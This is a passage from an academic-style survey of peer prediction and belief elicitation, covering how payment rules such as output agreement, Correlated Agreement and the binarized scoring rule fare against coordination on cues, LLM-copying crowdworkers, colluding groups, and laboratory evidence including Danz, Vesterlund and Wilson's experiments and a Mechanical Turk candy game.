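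Others do not want to rely on this. Shnayder and colleagues consider it a valid concern that otherwise honest agents may start to misreport once they see from a payment rule that misreporting pays. Kong and colleagues use "focal" in a sense closer to payoff dominance than to Schelling's idea, because they require honesty to be the best-paid equilibrium. This requirement removes the conflict between the equilibrium that stands out and the one that pays most, but agents must still form the right expectations.

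Waggoner and Chen also describe adding a trusted player who is always honest and might take part in one game out of a thousand. Under output agreement, such a player could draw attention to honesty but could not alone end an equilibrium in which everyone says "1", because by the first threshold above, honesty becomes the better reply only when at least three quarters of peers are honest. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule needs far fewer trusted players because agents who give the same report on every task earn nothing when paired with each other.

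### Paying for effort

A payer can cover the cost of effort by scaling up the payments, as with Miller and colleagues' method. Suppose obtaining a signal costs c and the payer multiplies every payment by B. If the peer is honest, output agreement gives an honest agent 0.70B − c, while always saying "1" gives 0.55B at no cost. Honesty is therefore worth the effort only if B is greater than c/0.15. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, honesty earns 0.195B − c and a constant report earns nothing, so B must be greater than c/0.195. If reading an essay costs a grader ten cents' worth of time, a match must be worth more than about 67 cents under the first rule and about 51 cents under the second. Shnayder and colleagues note that the payer needs to know the highest cost an agent might face.

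Dishonest peers raise these amounts. If one peer in ten always says "1", the gain from effort under output agreement falls from 0.15 to 0.09, so a match must be worth more than $1.11. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the amount rises only to 57 cents.

Effort also changes which equilibrium is safer. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, an honest agent whose peer is equally likely to be honest or lazy earns 0.0975B − c, which is positive only if a match pays more than $1.03. Between 51 cents and $1.03, the equilibrium in which everyone is honest pays the most, but an agent this unsure about her peer does better to do nothing. To make honesty risk dominant as well, a payer has to offer twice the minimum.

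### Agreeing on something other than the answer

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that these calculations leave out an option agents usually have. The theorems assume that each agent observes one signal per task and can only report it, distort it or ignore it. But a student who glances at an essay can also see its length, its formatting and its grammatical mistakes. These features take almost no effort to observe, and other students see them too.

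Suppose the graders' impressions follow the two-signal example, half of the essays are long, and length is unrelated to quality. If both graders write "good" for long essays and "bad" for short ones, they always agree on the bonus essay and agree on the penalty essays half the time. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, they earn 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each, compared with 0.195 for reading the essays and reporting honestly. Random ordering prevents graders from coordinating on an essay's position in the list, but they can still coordinate on its length.

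Following length can pay more than honesty even when the cue is imperfect or only some graders use it. If two graders who follow length classify it the same way 70 percent of the time, they earn 0.20 each, which is more than honesty pays. With a perfect cue, following length pays more than honesty once about 28 percent of peers follow it, even before counting the effort saved.

Gao and colleagues prove that this problem affects every mechanism that works without information about how signals are distributed. Of any two kinds of signal that such a mechanism can elicit honestly, one pays agents at least as much as the other. In some settings, that signal is the easy cue and the other is the one the payer wants. Agents then earn at least as much from reporting the cue, because the mechanism's payments don't depend on which signal the payer wants. If the intended signal also takes more effort,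 every agent is strictly better off reporting the cue.

The result shows that such settings exist for every mechanism, but it doesn't show that every task is one of them. Shnayder and colleagues give a condition under which agents have no reason to switch. The most the Correlated Agreement rule can pay for reporting any feature of a task is the sum of the positive entries in that feature's Δ table. If this sum is larger for the intended signal than for every alternative, honest reporting still pays the most. Verifying this is hard because the payer would have to consider everything agents might notice, even the colour of a picture's top-left pixel.

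### Checking some of the answers

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose is to compare some reports with those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, and to pay a fixed amount for the rest. Since no agent's payment depends on her peers, she doesn't need to predict them. If the evaluator checks each report with probability p, and a checked report earns y on average with effort and y₀ without, honesty is a dominant strategy whenever

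p(y − y₀) > c

Suppose the evaluator's impressions relate to a grader's in the same way an honest peer's do. Suppose also that checked reports are paid under Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, with a match worth five dollars. Effort then raises the payment for a checked report by 5 × 0.195, or about 98 cents. If effort costs ten cents, the evaluator has to check a little over 10 percent of reports to make effort worthwhile.

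Peer payments, which compare the unchecked reports with one another, also reward graders for following essay length together. If the course applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to the unchecked reports, honest graders earn about 88 cents per essay after subtracting the cost of effort, while graders who all follow length earn $2.50 for every unchecked essay. Honesty becomes the better-paid equilibrium only when the evaluator checks at least 65 percent of reports. Gao and colleagues prove that, under a general condition, paying a fixed amount for each unchecked report never requires more checks than peer payments. All the mechanisms they found that don't require knowledge of the distribution meet this condition when a suitable cue is available. Their comparison counts only checks and assumes that the payments cost the payer nothing, as with marks or points.

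Gao and colleagues also describe a scheme by de Alfaro and colleagues that arranges students in layers. Trusted evaluators check the top layer, and the payer compares each lower layer's reports with those of the layer above. If students in the top layer have enough reason to be honest, so do those below them, and honesty is the only equilibrium. The argument requires every student to know which layer they are in.

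### Workers who copy from a language model

Workers can easily get a common cue, without prior agreement, by asking a language model for the answers. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and used keystrokes, pasted text and other traces to detect participants who might have used a model to write at least one answer. They suspected 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on Amazon Mechanical Turk. These figures are rough because each group had only about 50 people and the suspicions could not be confirmed with certainty. They also include people who used a model only to polish their own words. The difference between the platforms is still large enough to matter for the thresholds above. On Prolific, a request not to use AI reduced suspected use to zero.

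*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) modifies the Correlated Agreement rule so that workers who copy a model's answers earn nothing. The payer first asks the model the same questions, then chooses each bonus question and its penalty questions so that the model gave the same answer to all of them. Workers who copy the model then agree as often on the penalty questions as on the bonus question. The same method would work for essays if the payer compared long essays only with long ones. Honest graders would still agree more often about the same essay than about two different essays of equal length.

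The correction is complete only if the payer's sample accounts for everything that the copied answers have in common with one another and with the truth. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this on 3,459 social media comments that workers had rated for toxicity and related qualities, and on 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers that workers had compared. Some correlation remained even when the copied answers and the payer's sample came from the same model, so a worker who reads the question and blends her own opinion with the model's answer might still gain. But when the payer used the same model as the workers, two people's answers generally had more in common after the correction than two copied answers did, or than a copied answer and a person's. This weaker condition is enough to make honesty better than copying some or all of the answers without looking at the questions.

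They then replaced some of the recorded workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4's answers, answered at random or mostly gave the most common answer. In the chatbot comparisons, the modified rule scored a real worker above a cheater about 85 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the original rule. On the toxicity ratings, the rate rose only from 89 to 91 percent. All five models in the study were much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the gap between human and copied answers may have changed since.

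Spot checks become less effective as the answers workers can copy from a model improve. Suppose the model is wrong on a share e of tasks, a careful worker corrects all its errors, care costs the worker c per task, and the payer checks every answer and pays B for each correct one. Care then raises the worker's expected payment per task by eB, so B must exceed c/e for care to be worthwhile. If care costs ten cents per task, B must be more than one dollar when the model errs on 10 percent of tasks, ten dollars at 1 percent, and a hundred dollars at 0.1 percent. Checking only some of the answers raises these amounts further.

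Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that payments must grow without limit under any rule that depends only on which answers are correct, including rules with random checks or bonuses for overall accuracy. Their solution is to plant errors. A payer who controls the AI assistant can make it answer a random 5 percent of tasks wrongly and pay a bonus to workers who correct those answers. A bonus of just over two dollars then covers ten cents of effort, however rarely the assistant errs by itself. Workers must not be able to recognise the planted errors, or they can save their effort for those tasks.

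### Groups that misreport together

Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) ask in *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* how large a group has to be before its members gain by reporting dishonestly while everyone else remains honest.

In one example, 100 agents each see a high or a low signal, and two thirds of signals are high. An agent who sees high expects another agent to have seen high with probability 0.8, and one who sees low expects another to have seen low with probability 0.6. The payer uses Miller and colleagues' method with a version of the quadratic rule and pays each agent the average of her scores against the other 99. If everyone reports honestly, each agent's expected payment is 0.627.

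Suppose that 40 agents agree in advance to report "high" whatever they see. Each of them earns 0.92 from every fellow member and 0.52 on average from every honest agent, so her expected payment is

(39 × 0.92 + 60 × 0.52)/99 ≈ 0.678

The agreement benefits all of its members. This requires a group of at least 28 agents, or 29 with the logarithmic rule, so changing the scoring rule offers little protection here.

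But a group this small has to trust its members. A member who sees "low" gains by breaking the agreement unless at least a third of the other agents are also in the group. Groups of 28 to 33 therefore profit only if members keep the agreement even when they would gain by breaking it, while groups of 35 or more don't depend on this.

More cautious agents might join only if the agreement leaves them no worse off whichever signal they see. In the group of 40, a member who sees a low signal expects 0.484 from reporting "high", but would expect 0.52 if everyone were honest. Han, Tao and colleagues show that such agents need a group of at least 45.

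Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with two positively correlated signals, no group of any size can gain by distorting its signals, because no pair of strategies earns more than 0.195. But a group could instead agree to base its reports on a shared cue, such as essay length. If 40 of 100 graders do this, each earns 0.5 × 39/99, or about 0.197, slightly more than honest graders earn even if their effort is free.

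All of this assumes that members make their plans before they see their signals. Han, Tao and colleagues give an example in which honesty can fail even against small groups if members can share what they have seen. They suggest that a payer can make sharing harder by assigning tasks at random and requiring answers within, say, 30 seconds.

### When agents hold different priors

The standard model also assumes a *common prior*: all agents start from the same beliefs about how signals are distributed. Miller and colleagues' method depends heavily on this assumption. In the essay example with the logarithmic rule, a report of "good" goes with a forecast of 71 percent that the peer writes "good", and a report of "bad" goes with a forecast of 54 percent. A grader does better to report "good" if she thinks the chance is above about 63 percent, and "bad" if she thinks it is below, whatever she actually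 saw.

A grader who knows she is stricter than most may have a bad impression of the essay and still think there is a 70 percent chance that her peer liked it. She then does best to write "good", even if she is certain that everyone else is honest. Waggoner and Chen make the same point about two diners who both think a restaurant deserves four stars. They may expect different ratings from others, because one is hard to please or the other is especially fond of Chinese food. Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum has this weakness too, because it assumes that people with the same opinion make the same prediction about everyone else.

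The Correlated Agreement rule allows more disagreement. Shnayder and colleagues note that it uses only the signs of the correlations, so agents may differ in accuracy and in their beliefs about one another as long as the signs are the same for every pair. For a yes-or-no question, each agent needs to believe only that her signal is positively correlated with her peers' signals. An agent who thinks her taste is the opposite of everyone else's would still do better to swap yes and no in her reports.

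Another method, by Witkowski and Parkes, lets each agent have a private prior. As Waggoner and Chen describe it, agents state the probability that a peer will have a good experience, once before their own experience and once after. The payer can then infer the agent's signal from whether the probability rose or fell, whatever its starting point. The method works only when there are two possible signals, and the payer has to ask people before they form an opinion, such as diners before a meal. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2025) instead looks for payments that keep honesty the best reply across a range of possible distributions.

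Unusual priors also affect agents who do not hold them. A grader who shares the payer's beliefs still has to consider whether her peers share them. If she suspects that a fifth of them are strict graders who will write "good" whatever they think of the essay, then under Miller and colleagues' method she has reason to hide her own bad impression, even though nobody in the group wants to deceive.

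## Laboratory tests of strictly proper rules

An experimenter can tell whether a report is honest only by knowing what the participant believes, so experimenters usually supply the belief. They tell participants that an event has, say, an 80 percent chance of happening, ask them how likely it is, pay them under the rule and check whether they report 80. Participants have nothing to estimate, so if many report 70, either the task confused them or something about the payments led them to misreport.

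In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) used this design to test the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. Many experimental economists had adopted the rule because, in theory, it makes honesty the best choice however risk averse people are.

### Reporting a number the experimenter supplies

About 60 University of Pittsburgh undergraduates took part in each version of the experiment. In each of ten rounds, a computer chose a red or a blue urn at random. Participants learned the chance that it had chosen the red one, which was 20, 30, 50, 70 or 80 percent, and reported this chance by moving a slider. They then saw two balls from the chosen urn, one at a time, and updated their report after each. The main results concern the first report in each round, because its honest answer is obvious.

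Danz and colleagues paid each participant for one of the three reports in two of the ten rounds, and the prize was eight dollars. They correctly told all participants that their most accurate guess would give them the largest chance of winning. One group also saw the exact chances of winning for every position of the slider. The table gives some of these chances for a participant who knows that red has an 80 percent chance. The last column, which participants did not see, combines the other two.

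| Report | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Reporting 70 percent lowered the overall chance of winning by one percentage point, which was worth eight cents. Each report had a one in fifteen chance of counting for payment, so the expected cost of the misreport was about half a cent.

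In this fully informed group, 41.5 percent of reports differed from the number that participants had just read, and 85 percent of participants misreported at least once. False reports were off by an average of 17 points, too much to be explained by accidentally misplacing the slider. They were much more common when the true chance was not 50 percent, and in those cases more than half of the false reports lay between the true chance and 50 percent.

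Danz and colleagues then varied how much participants knew. One group had the same information plus a calculator that took their true belief as input and showed the overall chance of winning for every possible report. Another group saw no numbers. Its members knew about the prize and that accuracy gave them the best chance of winning it. They could ask for the payment rule at the end, and one of the 60 did. A further group read a short description, also without numbers, of how the computer would decide whether they won. The table shows the percentage of false reports in each group. The last column counts only false reports that moved towards 50 percent, as a share of all reports made when the true chance was not 50 percent.

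| Information about the incentives | All reports | True chance 50% | Other true chances | Moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning | 41.5 | 24.6 | 52.8 | 28.3 |
| Exact chances and calculator | 32.5 | 21.6 | 39.8 | 16.9 |
| Description without numbers | 24.5 | 19.6 | 27.8 | 10.8 |
| No numbers | 21.7 | 23.8 | 20.3 | 5.8 |

About a fifth of reports were false even when participants saw no payment figures, so some people misunderstand or disregard the task whatever the payments are. But showing participants the payments roughly doubled that rate. Half of those who saw no payment figures reported the true chance in all ten rounds, compared with 15 percent of those who saw full payment information.

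The same change occurred within a single group that learned the incentives gradually. Its members were given no numbers at first, but after each round they saw the chances of winning that their reports had earned. False reports rose from 21.7 percent in the first two rounds to 34.1 percent in the last two.

Danz and colleagues conclude that a rule should be *behaviourally incentive compatible*, meaning that its incentives encourage honesty in real people as well as in theory. They propose two minimum requirements. First, people who know the incentives should report honestly more often than people who do not. Second, most people who choose directly among the possible payments should pick the one that is best in theory. The binarized rule fails the first requirement. The quadratic rule also failed it in an online test with 60 people in each group, where 39.2 percent of reports were false when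 participants saw the numbers and 25.6 percent were false when they did not.

The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that people choose the report with the highest expected payoff when the alternatives are almost as good. It doesn't contradict the theorem that the rule is strictly proper, because participants who misreported did lower their chance of winning. It also doesn't show that payment is harmful, because the participants who saw no numbers were playing for the same eight dollars.

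### Why reports moved towards the middle

Economists had long attributed cautious reports under the quadratic rule to risk aversion. That explanation should not apply to the binarized rule, and the experiment found no evidence that it did. At the end of the experiment, participants chose between sure amounts of money and lotteries. Their choices did not predict how often they had misreported or whether they had shifted their reports towards 50 percent.

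A better explanation starts from the two chances of winning shown on the screen. A participant who moves her report from 80 to 70 percent lowers her chance by five percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by fifteen if it is blue. To see that this is a bad trade, she has to weight the two changes by 80 and 20 percent and add them up. If she skips this step and gives blue a weight of 30 percent because losing there looks so bad, then 70 percent is the best report under her own weights. The binarized rule protects against distorted probabilities only if people first combine the two chances into one.

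Other participants seem to have wanted a similar chance of winning with either urn. One explained that a report of 50 percent wins the prize 75 percent of the time, whichever urn the computer picks. This is correct, but someone who is told 80 percent would win 84 percent of the time by reporting it.

The calculator was meant to separate these explanations by combining the chances for people. Danz and colleagues compared the groups, looking at cases where the true chance was not 50 percent. They attribute 38 percent of the false reports in these cases to the task itself, about 25 percent to difficulty combining the chances, and 37 percent to other features of the incentives. The estimate for difficulty combining the chances may be too low, because only in the calculator group did people who scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking misreport less, which suggests that others did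 not use the calculator well.

A larger prize might not help much. A misreport would cost more in dollars, but the percentages on the screen would stay the same, so anyone who prefers two similar chances of winning would still face the same trade-off. Danz and colleagues did not try larger prizes in this experiment.

### Choosing among the payments alone

To test the requirement about direct choice, Danz and colleagues removed the question about beliefs. They offered 162 people eleven pairs of lottery tickets, each with one red and one blue ticket. They told participants the chance that the red ticket would count, but not which pair was best. The pairs had the same chances of winning as the binarized rule gives for reports from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten.

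Most participants did not choose the best pair. When the red ticket had a 20 percent chance of counting, 50.6 percent of choices were closer to the middle than the best pair and 19.8 percent were closer to the nearer extreme, so at most 30 percent were right. When the chance was 30 percent, 38.3 percent were closer to the middle and 18.5 percent were closer to the nearer extreme, so at most 43 percent were right. The choices were more scattered than the reports of people who answered a question about probability. The question at least reminds participants which number to give, whereas participants who see only a menu of lotteries have to work it out.

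In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson call such a menu a direct test because it shows how people respond to the incentives alone. They call tests of behaviour within the mechanism indirect, and conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage honesty.

### How secure the finding is

In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data and again found that reports moved towards the middle. Their checks show that the result doesn't depend on one choice of statistical method, but they tested no new participants.

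Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new experiment in which conference attendees would predict outcomes of the UK National Lottery, whose probabilities anyone can calculate. Lehmann planned to show the details of the binarized rule to a randomly chosen half of them. Lehmann hoped for 140 participants, but the registry records eight and gives no results.

The strongest support therefore still comes from the original laboratory, where the pattern appeared in several groups and in choices among lottery tickets. Danz and colleagues also looked for the pattern in a study of beliefs that they did not supply.

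### A changed conclusion about gender and competition

In 2007, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men chose to compete more often than women who performed equally well, partly because the men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated the study online with students in California. The participants added two-digit numbers for two minutes, first for 50 cents per correct answer and then in a four-person tournament that paid the winner two dollars per correct answer. For a third round, they chose between the two pay schemes. Finally, they stated the probability that they had finished in each of the four places in their group, and the binarized rule gave them a chance of winning four dollars based on their report. Half of the participants saw the chances of winning the four dollars for each possible report.

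Among the 74 participants who saw no numbers, men rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points higher than women with the same performance did. Men were also 26 points more likely to choose the tournament, and controlling for confidence reduced this gap to 15 points. Both findings match the original study. Among the 68 who saw the numbers, the gap in confidence was only four points and not statistically significant. The gap in choosing the tournament was 36 points, and controlling for confidence did not reduce it. A researcher with only the second group's data would have concluded that confidence does not explain why men compete more.

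If everyone's report moves towards the same middle value, the reports of the groups with the most extreme beliefs move the furthest, and differences between groups shrink. In this case men held the more extreme beliefs. A researcher who uses these reports to account for confidence captures only part of it, and attributes the effect of the rest to gender.

However, these samples are small. The two estimates of the confidence gap differ by 11 percentage points, but the 95 percent margin on that difference, based on their standard errors, is about 15 points either way, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance. The study shows how easily a distorted measure can change a conclusion, but it is weaker evidence than the urn experiment that the information caused the change.

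### Evidence for the binarized rule

The binarized scoring rule has done better in comparisons of the two main rules. Hossain and Okui tested both with 153 students at Hokkaido University. The students knew how many of the 100 balls in an urn were red, blue or black, and reported the chance that a randomly drawn ball would be a particular colour. After ten practice rounds in which they saw the results under both rules, they made one report for money under each. An honest report had the same expected payment under either rule.

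The average squared error was 106 under the binarized rule and 170 under the quadratic rule, with errors in percentage points. The square roots of these averages give typical errors of about 10 and 13 points, an improvement of about three points. Hossain and Okui report an improvement of eight points because they take the square root of the difference between the averages. Students who had been more risk averse in an earlier task reported numbers closer to 50 under the quadratic rule but not under the binarized one, as the theory predicts.

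A companion experiment with 62 students in Hong Kong tested a case where the theory predicts no difference between the two rules. The students saw ten forecasts of a company's earnings and estimated the true figure. The errors were symmetric, so even a risk-averse student should report roughly the average forecast under either rule. The students did about equally well under both.

The urn experiment had two weaknesses. Each student saw both rules and may have guessed what the experimenters were comparing. Hossain and Okui also left out some observations. According to Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, these included reports more than 20 points from the true probability, except those that erred towards 50 percent without passing it. Hossain and Okui say that other exclusion criteria gave similar results.

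Erkal and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing separate groups of 60 people in Melbourne and excluding nobody. Among risk-averse participants, reports for probabilities other than 50 percent were off by an average of 9 points under the binarized rule and 15 under the quadratic rule. Risk-neutral participants were off by 12 points under the binarized rule and 10 under the quadratic rule, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all participants, the average errors were about 10 and 13 points, much as in Hokkaido.

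These results are compatible with those of Danz and colleagues because the studies asked different questions. Hossain and Okui, like Erkal and colleagues, explained the incentives to everyone and asked which rule did better. Neither study had a group that saw no numbers. It may well be that the binarized rule distorts reports less than the quadratic rule and that both distort them more than a simple assurance that honesty pays. The studies do disagree about the cause of the quadratic rule's problems, since Danz and colleagues found no relation between risk attitudes and false reports under that rule either.

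Evidence on paying by lottery is also mixed outside these comparisons. Reinhard Selten and colleagues reported in 1999 that lottery payments made people behave less like risk-neutral agents than money did. But in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries* (2012), Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout found that lottery payments led people to report probabilities as if they valued money linearly.

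### Paid rules against unpaid questions

An experimenter can also ask for reports without paying for them. Danz and colleagues cite several studies in which strictly proper rules did better than payments that reward dishonesty, and three from 2010 to 2015 in which paid reports did better than unpaid ones. To judge the reports, some researchers compare them with known probabilities or actual outcomes, while others check whether a person's probabilities add up to 100 percent or fit that person's later decisions. A method can do well on one measure and badly on another.

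More recent work is less favourable to payment. Charness, Gneezy and Rasocha (2021) reviewed the literature in *Experimental methods* and concluded that unpaid questions seem to do about as well as complicated paid ones. In an online experiment with known probabilities, Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, found no difference in average accuracy, though less-educated participants were more accurate when paid.

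In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) compared participants' reports of known probabilities under the binarized rule, with no payment for accuracy, and under a procedure named after Becker, DeGroot and Marschak. In the last, the participant states a probability, such as 80 percent, and the computer draws a random number between 0 and 100. If the number is above 80, the participant receives a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning the prize. Otherwise, the participant wins the prize if the event occurs. Stating the true probability is best because it always gives the participant the better of the two chances.

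Both paid methods took longer than simply asking and seemed harder to participants. The binarized rule led to systematically larger errors than simply asking, and the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure did too, but less so. People with better numerical skills made smaller errors under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, but not under the binarized rule. According to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary from the research centre that funded the work, participants who found the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure difficult often tried harder and became more accurate.

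This procedure did better than the binarized rule even though it penalises misreporting less. If the true chance is 80 percent, a participant who reports 70 loses out only when the random number falls between 70 and 80. She then receives a ticket with a 75 percent chance of winning, on average, instead of an 80 percent chance. This happens one time in ten, so the misreport lowers her overall chance of winning by half a percentage point, compared with a full point under the binarized rule. How people understand a method seems to matter more here than how heavily it penalises errors of this size.

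### Simpler questions

One response is to ask participants for less information and make the incentive for honesty more obvious. Danz and colleagues suggest asking which event is most likely and paying a fixed amount if it occurs. A participant who thinks red has an 80 percent chance then expects to win 80 percent of the time by naming red and 20 percent by naming blue. The gap is much smaller under the binarized rule, where an honest report wins 84 percent of the time and a slightly dishonest one wins 83 percent.

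The original study of gender and competition used a question of this kind, paying participants a dollar if they guessed their rank correctly. In 2022, María Recalde and Lise Vesterlund repeated it with 263 participants. Women were 25 percentage points less likely than men to say they had come first. Accounting for these answers reduced the gender gap in choosing the tournament from 28 to 19 percentage points.

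However, this payment is proper but not strictly proper, so the payer no longer learns the probability. This may not matter if the payer needs to know only whether a belief is above or below a threshold. To find out whether someone thinks an event has more than a 30 percent chance, for example, the payer can offer a choice between a prize if the event occurs and a lottery ticket with a 30 percent chance of the same prize. Someone who believes the event has a 50 percent chance would expect the ticket to lower their chance of winning by 20 percentage points.

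### Correcting reports with a curve

A payer who needs exact probabilities can instead correct the reports afterwards, as in the earlier method that used rolls of a die. In the version that Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues published in 2009, participants report known probabilities under the quadratic rule, and the researcher fits a curve that relates those probabilities to the reports. The researcher then uses the curve in reverse to infer what participants believe from their reports about events whose probabilities they haven't been told.

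The Hokkaido data can illustrate the calculation, although the method is usually meant to account for differences between individuals too. Hossain and Okui's fitted line for the quadratic rule starts at 8.3 percent and rises by 0.84 points for each point of true probability. A participant told that the true probability was 80 percent would report about 75.5 percent on average. Working backwards, a researcher would infer a belief of about 79 percent from a report of 75 percent.

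Hossain and Okui object that people may not distort their reports in the same way in both parts. Someone might be cautious about coloured balls but bold about their own test results, so the curve would correct the wrong error. Compared with the binarized rule, the method also requires more assumptions about how people value money and weigh probabilities. Hossain and Okui see no clear way to extend it from probabilities to other quantities, such as averages.

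Corrections also become unreliable when the curve is nearly flat. Danz and colleagues estimate that reports moved about 15 percent of the way towards the middle when the true chance was 30 or 70 percent, and 29 percent of the way when it was 20 or 80. On these figures, people told the chance is 70 percent report about 67 on average, and people told it is 80 percent report about 71, so a ten-point difference in what they know becomes a four-point difference in what they report. The correction stretches those four points back into ten, so a participant who accidentally sets the slider four points too high appears to hold a belief ten points higher.

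No correction can separate different beliefs that lead to the same report, and Danz and colleagues found this limit in their data on gender and competition. They could move some reports from participants who saw no numbers to the middle and get results similar to those from participants who saw the numbers. But they could not start with the reports from participants who saw the numbers and recover the original gap in confidence.

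### Beliefs that people bring with them

Experimenters can detect dishonest reports when they give participants the probabilities. But the main reason to pay for beliefs is to learn something the payer does not know, and here the experimenter already knows the answer. Participants only have to copy a number, so the design cannot show whether payment makes people study a question more carefully before they answer. It also depends on participants accepting the stated probability. Someone with a hunch that the computer has chosen blue may honestly believe a different number.

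The updated reports in the urn experiment are a little closer to ordinary beliefs, because participants had to work out what each ball implied about the urn. Only 6.9 percent of these reports matched the exact calculation, excluding cases in which a ball settled the question, so Danz and colleagues counted those that were more than 15 points off. In the fully informed group, 33 percent were that far off, compared with 25 to 28 percent in the groups with the calculator, the description or no numbers. When the evidence left some doubt, 11.6 percent of reports in the fully informed group were exactly 50 percent, compared with 2.9 percent in the group that saw no numbers. Knowing the incentives seems to draw reports towards the middle even when people form the belief themselves. For any one report, though, the experimenter cannot tell whether a participant misreported her belief or made a mistake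 in forming it.

People may also have a motive to misreport their beliefs about others. In *Belief elicitation under competing motivations*, Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue asked participants in an experiment on giving how often others gave. When accuracy earned nothing, people who had given nothing themselves said that giving was rare, and a simple payment for accuracy did not reduce this bias. An experimenter can show that such answers are wrong by comparing them with how much people actually gave, but this comparison can't distinguish someone who knows better and wants to look less selfish from someone who has sincerely come to believe the answer.

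## Experiments in which people are paid by comparison with their peers

Experimenters can test peer prediction by giving participants their signals, as Danz and colleagues gave participants a probability, and checking whether participants report those signals. Few have done so. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms for paying people when the right answer isn't known, found experiments with human participants for only a few of them, and judged the evidence too weak to recommend any for science, policy or business. Most of the mechanisms are also hard to explain, and a payment rule can hardly change what participants report if they don't understand it.

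In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled test of which equilibrium people choose. Their rules were simple enough to show players as a small table of payments.

### A game about candy

Groups of three or four workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk played the same game for 20 or 30 rounds. In each round, the computer picked one of two houses with equal probability and gave each player a piece of candy from it. House A gave a player an M&M with probability 0.2 and house B with probability 0.7. Otherwise, the player got a gummy bear. Players saw only their own candy, and each then claimed to have one kind or the other. After each round they saw how many of the others had made each claim, but they could not talk to each other. Each player earned a dollar for taking part, plus the average of their rewards over all rounds.

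The instructions said that players could claim either kind of candy and that nobody could check. Gao and colleagues included this to reassure workers who associate lying with punishment, but it also removed some of the ordinary pressure to be honest.

In the first two versions of the game, the payment in dollars depended on the player's claim and that of one other player, whom the computer chose at random:

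| Player claims | Other player claims | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M&M's | M&M's | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| M&M's | Gummy bears | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gummy bears | M&M's | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Gummy bears | Gummy bears | 1.20 | 1.50 |

Both rules are strictly proper. If a player has gummy bears, the probability that another player has them too is 0.66. If the others are honest, she expects to earn 90 cents in treatment 1 by telling the truth and 57 cents by claiming M&M's. But three honest players earn an average of 91 cents each, while three who always claim M&M's earn $1.50 each in every round.

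In treatment 1, the share of games in which everyone's strategy was to always claim M&M's rose from 8 percent at the start to about 46 percent at the end. A third of players used this strategy throughout, and another third switched to it. About 15 percent of players were honest from beginning to end, but only about 5 percent of games ended with everyone honest. Gao and colleagues inferred these strategies with a statistical model of each player's sequence of candies and claims. A simpler check of whether the claims fitted a fixed strategy gave almost the same results.

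Treatment 2 paid the same for both constant answers, which Gao and colleagues hoped would make it harder for players to settle on one. More players started out honest, 32 percent instead of 16, but 36 percent of games still ended with everyone claiming gummy bears. Players could still single out one answer because 55 percent of the candies were gummy bears. In the exit survey, some said they had deliberately coordinated on the more common candy.

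When a rule compares each player with only one other, some constant answer always pays more than honesty, as Jurca and Faltings proved. Treatments 3 and 4 avoided this by using groups of four and making each payment depend on all three other claims:

| Others who claim M&M's | Treatment 3: player claims M&M's | Treatment 3: player claims gummy bears | Treatment 4: player claims M&M's | Treatment 4: player claims gummy bears |
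|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

In treatment 3, four players who all make the same claim are not in equilibrium, because each earns 80 cents and could earn 90 by switching. In treatment 4 they are in equilibrium but earn only 15 cents each, compared with 50 for honesty. Both changes kept players away from shared constant answers, but no game in either treatment ended with everyone honest:

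| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 | Treatment 3 | Treatment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected payment if all are honest | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Average payment earned | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Games ending at the most common constant-answer equilibrium | 46% | 36% | under 5% | under 2% |
| Games ending with everyone honest | about 5% | under 4% | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the players in treatment 3 made nearly random claims, perhaps because they found the payment table too complicated. In treatment 4, 26 percent of players were always claiming M&M's by the end, probably because that column contains the largest payment.

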